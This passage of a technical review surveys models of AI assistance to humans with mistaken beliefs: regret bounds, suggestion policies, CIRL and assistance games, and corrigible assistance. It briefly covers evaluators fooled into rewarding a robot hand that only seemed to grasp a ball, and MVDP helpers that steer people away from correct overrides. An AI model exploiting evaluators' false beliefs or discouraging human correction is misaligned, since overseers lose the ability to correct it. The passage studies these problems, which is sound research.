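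The measure of the AI's performance is its regret, which is how much more it would have earned with the best single policy, given what the human did in each episode. If there are T episodes and the human's policy changes from one to the next by at most an amount proportional to T^(−α), the regret grows no faster than T^max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4). The average regret per episode therefore shrinks toward zero whenever α is above 0. If α is 1, the human's total change over all episodes is bounded, as it might be for a driver who gradually gets used to a car. Running 100 times as many episodes then cuts the bound on average regret by a factor of about 7.

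The result depends on this slow change. If the human can change by a fixed amount in every episode (α = 0), an efficient algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would also solve a problem of learning from noisy data that researchers widely believe to be intractable.

The AI also changes its own policy gradually, by averaging policies it computes from recent histories of different lengths. Radanovic and colleagues first describe a simpler method that restarts at fixed intervals, but they worry that people would react badly to the sudden changes.

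An AI can have low regret without helping as much as it could. If the human in the lane example overrides the AI every time, the AI's choice of lane never makes a difference, so an AI that always takes the fast lane has no regret. It never learns that the human would have accepted the middle lane. Radanovic and colleagues acknowledge that regret can be less useful when the human adapts to the AI. They prove that low regret leads to a good joint result only in tasks where the AI can limit the damage from the human's mistakes.

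### A user who may ignore suggestions

In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026), the AI suggests an action, which the user accepts with probability *a*; otherwise, the user follows their own habits. The AI makes no commitment, and the user need not optimize anything.

One of their examples shows how good suggestions can do harm. A user first goes left or right. Left gives 0.5 and ends the task. Right leads to a second choice, where right gives 1 and left gives −1. An inexperienced user goes left at first and so gets 0.5, but would choose at random at the second step. An AI that suggests the optimal actions recommends going right both times:

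- With probability 1 − a, the user ignores the first suggestion, goes left and gets 0.5.
- With probability a, the user goes right. They then accept the second suggestion with probability a and get 1, or choose at random, which is worth 0 on average.

The expected result is (1 − a)/2 + a². If a is between 0 and 1/2, this is less than the 0.5 the user would get without help. The lowest value is about 0.44, at a = 1/4. The suggestions lead the user into a situation that the user can handle only by continuing to accept help. An AI that knew the value of a would recommend going left at first whenever a was below 1/2.

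If the AI knows the user's habits and their chance of accepting a suggestion, it can find the best suggestions by solving an ordinary MDP. This avoids the NP-hardness of MVDPs, because the user's behavior does not depend on the AI's plans for later steps. For the same reason, a promise from the AI can't influence the user.

When the AI doesn't know the user, it starts with a range of possible users and updates their probabilities after each action. Dieckow and Murena tested this on a small grid, where simulated users were drawn to some landmarks and avoided others. When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the learning AI did significantly better than one that always suggested the optimal action, and it matched an AI that already knew the user. In a separate test with known users, the most harmful error was greatly overestimating how often the user would accept suggestions. When users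 became less willing to accept over time, an AI that could also stay silent saved its suggestions for the states where they mattered most.

### Wrong beliefs that come from forgetting

In an MVDP, the human's model is wrong in the same way throughout. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) instead gives the human a correct model but an unreliable memory. The simulated user has to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching end of a corridor. At each step, the user forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability θ. When θ is 0.4, the user still remembers a given sighting after five steps only about 8% of the time.

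The user plans as well as this memory allows. With perfect memory, they look once and go straight to the goal. At θ = 0.4 they look several times, and at 0.7 they go back to check. A user who instantly forgets everything guesses without looking. An observer who didn't know about the memory problem might mistake some of this behavior for irrationality. An AI that watched the user's actions for 100 steps estimated θ with an average error of less than 0.01.

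Zhu and colleagues then let the AI help. It could stay silent, remind the user of something they had seen, or suggest an action, which carried a larger penalty. It learned to leave users who remembered well alone and to give moderately forgetful users more reminders and suggestions. For users with θ of 0.9 or more, it relied more on suggesting actions, since they would soon forget a reminder. The reminders correct false beliefs, but the simulated user always trusts them. A driver who overestimates the risk of a crash might not accept a correction so readily.

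### Evidence from people

The experiments described so far all use simulated humans. Some studies of real people support the premise that humans often fail to defer to a more accurate machine. Çelikok and colleagues cite experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues on legal decisions, in which the machine's advice was more accurate than people's final decisions.

In *When Suboptimal Rules* (2015), Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues tested whether compromise advice can help. They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them into six groups of 50. Each group played one of two games with no advice, optimal advice or deliberately suboptimal advice.

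In one game, the participant offers to buy a company. Its value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the seller knows it. The company is worth x times as much to the participant. The seller accepts any offer above the company's value to them, so if they accept an offer of 60, the company is worth 30 to them on average. If x is 1.6, it is worth an average of 48 to the participant, who loses 12 on average. The best offer is 0 if x is below 2 and 100 if x is above 2. Only 3% of participants without advice made the best offer.

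The suboptimal adviser moved its advice toward what people find intuitive. For x = 1.6, it recommended an offer of about 11 instead of 0. Following this advice loses about 0.2 on average, whereas an offer of 60 loses 7.2. With optimal advice, 35% of offers were within 10 of the best one when x was below 2, and 43% when x was above 2. With suboptimal advice, the shares were 40% and 64%.

In the other game, participants estimated the chance that two students in a class share a birthday. When they were given the correct answer as advice, 28% to 38% of their estimates were still wrong by more than 20 percentage points, depending on class size. When they were given suboptimal advice, 16% to 32% of their estimates were wrong by that much.

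These results support the idea that a compromise can work better than the optimal action if people are more likely to accept it. But the reported significance tests compare all three groups, including the one without advice, so they don't establish that suboptimal advice beat optimal advice. The games also differ from an MVDP, since participants received advice on separate decisions and could ignore it without penalty. An AI driver, by contrast, acts directly on the world, and the human has to decide whether to stop it.

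Trust may also have affected people's offers. For x = 1 and x = 3, both advisers recommended the same offer, yet people made better offers with the adviser that gave suboptimal advice elsewhere. Elmalech and colleagues suggest that people trusted this adviser more because of its earlier advice. *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction* (Levy and Sarne, 2016) presents two methods for advising the same person many times, one designed to raise profit and the other to raise satisfaction with the adviser. In tests with hundreds of people, each method achieved its aim. On the other measure, each did at least as well as no advice, optimal advice or suboptimal advice designed for a single interaction.

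## How the model compares with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

The helper in an MVDP knows what the human wants but has to plan around what the human believes. In a better-known model, the AI doesn't know what the human wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this model, known as CIRL, and later work usually calls models of this kind assistance games.

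In a CIRL game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. This parameter might represent a destination or a preference for one product over another. Only the human sees θ, at the start of the game. Both know the distribution from which θ is drawn (the common prior) and use the same transition probabilities. At each step, they see the state, choose actions simultaneously, and then see each other's actions.

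The robot has to learn about θ from what the human does, which gives the human a reason to act informatively. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected people to behave this way would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1 instead of 1.02, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 instead of 45.9.

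### Why a common prior matters

To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. The human's action then reveals something about θ. Adding the coordinator turns the game into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a problem in which a single agent can't see the whole state and acts on probabilities about it. Because θ is the only thing hidden, the robot needs to track just the current state and its beliefs about θ.

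With 5 human actions and 10 possible values of θ, the coordinator still has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has all the information. Its method also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational.

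A coordinator can do this job because the two agents agree about everything except what only the human has seen. Before the human sees θ, both calculate the same expected reward for any pair of policies, so they rank all pairs alike. Seeing θ gives the human no reason to abandon the best plan, because if another action were better for some θ, including it in the plan would have raised the expected reward.

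In an MVDP, the human may refuse the coordinator's plan. In the lane example, the AI ranks an accepted fast lane first, at 9.2, while the human ranks the slow lane first, at 5. The AI therefore has to steer the human toward something they will accept.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) shows what happens without this disagreement. If both agents use the same transition probabilities and the human best-responds, the AI's half of the jointly optimal pair is already the best commitment. In the lane example, the best commitment would then be worth 9.2 instead of about 7.76, and the naive policy 9.2 instead of 4, so both would match the jointly optimal policy.

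| | MVDP | CIRL or assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the reward? | Both agents | Only the human |
| Who knows the true dynamics? | Only the AI, which also knows the human's version | Both agents |
| Do beliefs start from a common prior? | No, and neither agent revises its model | Yes |
| Does the AI commit first? | Yes | No, the standard solution plans both policies together |
| What does a human action tell the AI? | Nothing new about the human, whose response it can already predict | Something about what the human wants |

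### From demonstrations to working side by side

In 2017, Dimitrakakis and colleagues distinguished their work from CIRL partly by saying that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had applied CIRL only to two-stage games, in which the human demonstrates and the AI then imitates. This is accurate if a stage can last many steps. CIRL's definition covers joint action over any number of steps, but the 2016 examples all have a learning phase followed by a phase in which the robot acts alone. In the navigation experiment, for instance, the human steers the robot around a grid for half the available time.

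Assistance games have since become much larger. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one set in Minecraft, where a human and an AI work on a house at the same time and only the human can see the plan. It has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

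With a simulated human, the assistant cut the number of building actions the human needed from about 245 to 179 and built about 26% of the house. In a study with real people, participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant learned from the correction and removed others like them.

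The assistant trained with a simulated human that combined planning with imitation of real players, because simulated humans that only maximized reward predicted people's actions poorly. Corrections in Minecraft are good evidence about a player's plan, since a player who breaks a block knows exactly what will happen. An override in a car is weaker evidence about the driver's wishes, because the driver may be wrong about what would have happened without the override.

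Two papers from July 2026 provide theoretical guarantees. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, then the assistant sees only the action and responds. The human and the assistant learn separately, with no agreed code linking actions to preferences.

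Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both agents and compare their total reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, any shortfall grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), or √T if the agents start with a shared way to translate sequences of human actions into assistant policies, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage with a shrinking average shortfall unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Cooperation can therefore be computationally hard even when the agents share a goal and agree on the facts.

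Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which one human action is enough to reveal the goal. In their example, a human and a robot each have one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone. It then expects a human who wants B to be equally likely to place either block first, so seeing a block at the side only doubles the odds of A. If the human wants A but the robot began more than two-thirds sure of B, the robot still favors B and completes the wrong shape. The human can't prevent this, because placing a block on top would make A impossible.

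A robot that expects the human to communicate can do better. It reasons that a human who wanted B would have placed the block on top, which is unambiguous, so a block at the side must mean A. The human can now correct the robot, whatever the robot believed at first. This works because the human's action reliably reflects their goal. If the human acted on a mistaken belief about the facts, a robot that read the action as a deliberate signal could become very confident of the wrong goal.

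### When wrong beliefs look like preferences

The lane example shows how this can happen. Suppose an assistance-game AI knows the true risks, assumes the human knows them too, and has to infer C, the penalty the human assigns to an accident. The AI takes the fast lane, and the human overrides it and moves to the slow lane.

At the true risk of 2%, staying in the fast lane is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02C, while overriding is worth 4. The AI therefore concludes that the penalty C is above 290, although it is actually 30. Since the human also passed over the middle lane, the AI can raise this lower bound to 292. With a penalty that high, the slow lane is best, so the AI takes it from then on. The human accepts, and the pair gets 5. This is better than the 4 the naive helper gets, but well below the 7.62 available in the middle lane.

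Watching the human for longer wouldn't help, because a human who knew the true risks and assigned a penalty of 380 would reject the fast lane and accept the other two, just as the mistaken human does. But the slow lane is best for that human, while the middle lane is best for the mistaken one. To tell them apart, the AI needs other evidence, such as the human's own estimate of the risk. This is a practical consequence of the equivalence in Lemma 1, by which a disagreement about facts can reproduce any conflict between goals.

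The mistake would also affect other decisions. An AI that put the penalty at 292 would give up about 2.9 to avoid a 1% risk of an accident, when the human's real penalty justifies only about 0.3.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a way for AI systems to learn from human ratings when the evaluators are mistaken about what the AI did. It describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Human evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behavior. If the AI knew what the evaluators believed, it could attribute their approval to grasping the ball.

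Lang and Forré represent each course of events by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. The human's values assign a weight to each feature. The true value of a course of events is the weighted sum of its actual features, but the human's rating is the weighted sum of the features they believe were present. An AI that knows these beliefs can infer the weights from the ratings.

Their paper covers beliefs about what an AI has done, but the same correction works for forecasts. Suppose the human rates the fast lane at 2, the value they expect from it. An AI that applies the true risk of 2% solves 9.8 − 0.02C = 2 and calculates a penalty of 390. An AI that applies the human's estimate of 20% solves 8 − 0.2C = 2 and calculates the correct penalty of 30.

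Even if the AI knew the human's beliefs perfectly, it might not be able to infer C. If the human thought that no lane carried any risk, for example, none of their ratings would depend on C. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine the value of everything that could happen. They prove that a model is complete if the features of every possible course of events can be written as a weighted sum of the feature combinations the human believes in on various occasions.

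Lang and Forré also accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. An approximate belief model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but leave experiments to future work.

### When the AI is wrong about the world

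An MVDP helper makes the opposite assumption about overrides. When the human overrides an action that the helper considers best, the helper attributes the override to the human's wrong model, which is harmful if the human is right.

Suppose the road is icy and the human's estimates in the lane example are correct, while the AI still believes its own lower ones. The AI commits to the middle lane because it knows that the human will just accept it. The middle lane is truly worth 4.2, but the human would have got 5 by driving alone in the slow lane. The AI has steered the human away from an override that would have been correct if the AI had taken the fast lane.

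The option to override limits the damage, because a human who judges the risks correctly won't accept anything worth less than the 4 they can get by overriding. This fits Çelikok and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI given the wrong model still did about as well as the human alone. But if the penalty for overriding is more than 3, the human tolerates even the fast lane, which is now worth only 2. So although a high penalty protects a competent AI from a mistaken human, it also deters a competent human from correcting the AI's mistakes.

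An assistance-game AI would treat the human's override as evidence about the human's wishes. It might slow down because it thought the human was cautious, without suspecting that the road was icy. Assistance games and multi-view decision processes both assume that the AI's view of the road is correct, so the AI cannot learn from an override that this view is wrong.

### Committing to a policy to learn the reward

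Kleine Büning and colleagues keep the MVDP's assumption that the AI commits to a policy, but they make the reward unknown to the AI. In each episode, the human sees the AI's policy for that episode and responds, and the AI uses the response to learn about the reward.

Once the AI has fixed its policy, the human faces an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities are averages over the AI's actions, so the AI in effect designs the human's environment. In one of the experiments, the two control a cart on a 7×7 grid where every cell has four locked doors. At each step, the AI unlocks two of them and the human tries to move the cart. The human knows the locations of three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, and the AI doesn't. The AI's policy therefore creates a maze. The human's route through it reveals something about where the rewards are, and a route through a different maze can provide information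 that the first did not.

If the AI can create any transition probabilities it likes, there is a single policy it can follow for which the human's best response identifies the reward function, up to a change of scale and an added constant, which don't affect which policy is best. The policy in the proof depends on the true reward function, so the AI can't use it to discover the reward from scratch. But it can use the construction to check in one episode whether a particular guess is right.

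The practical algorithm keeps track of every reward function that is consistent with the human's responses so far. It picks one, commits to the best policy for that reward function, and uses the human's next response to rule out others. The average regret per episode converges to zero if the human best-responds, breaks ties at random, and can show that a guess is wrong whenever it leads the AI to a poor policy. Planning is easy because the two agents agree on the dynamics, so the AI only has to find the jointly optimal pair of policies for its current guess.

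Kleine Büning and colleagues tested this on the mazes, which have 392 states, and on randomly generated MDPs with 200 states, averaging the results over 5 runs. After only a few episodes, the algorithm had much lower regret than a standard method based on the human's response to a single policy. The advantage was similar over 10 runs in which the human made errors and the AI saw only the actions taken, not the full policy. The AI learned more from seeing the human in a new environment than from seeing them again in the same one.

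How much the AI can learn depends on influence, the quantity that Dimitrakakis and colleagues used to bound the helper's losses. If the AI has no influence on the transitions, it can't create new environments, so it has to learn from watching the human in just one. The human's actions reveal nothing about the reward if the human has no influence.

Part of the MVDP's difficulty returns when the human makes errors. Kleine Büning and colleagues consider a human who picks a random action with some probability but plans as if this never happens. They note that this resembles an MVDP, because the AI should plan with transition probabilities that include these errors while the human plans with ones that don't. As in an MVDP, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state.

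But both agents still know how the world works, so this model does not combine an AI that does not know the reward with a human who is wrong about the dynamics. If a human avoided a corridor because they wrongly believed its door was stuck, the AI would conclude that there was little of value behind the door.
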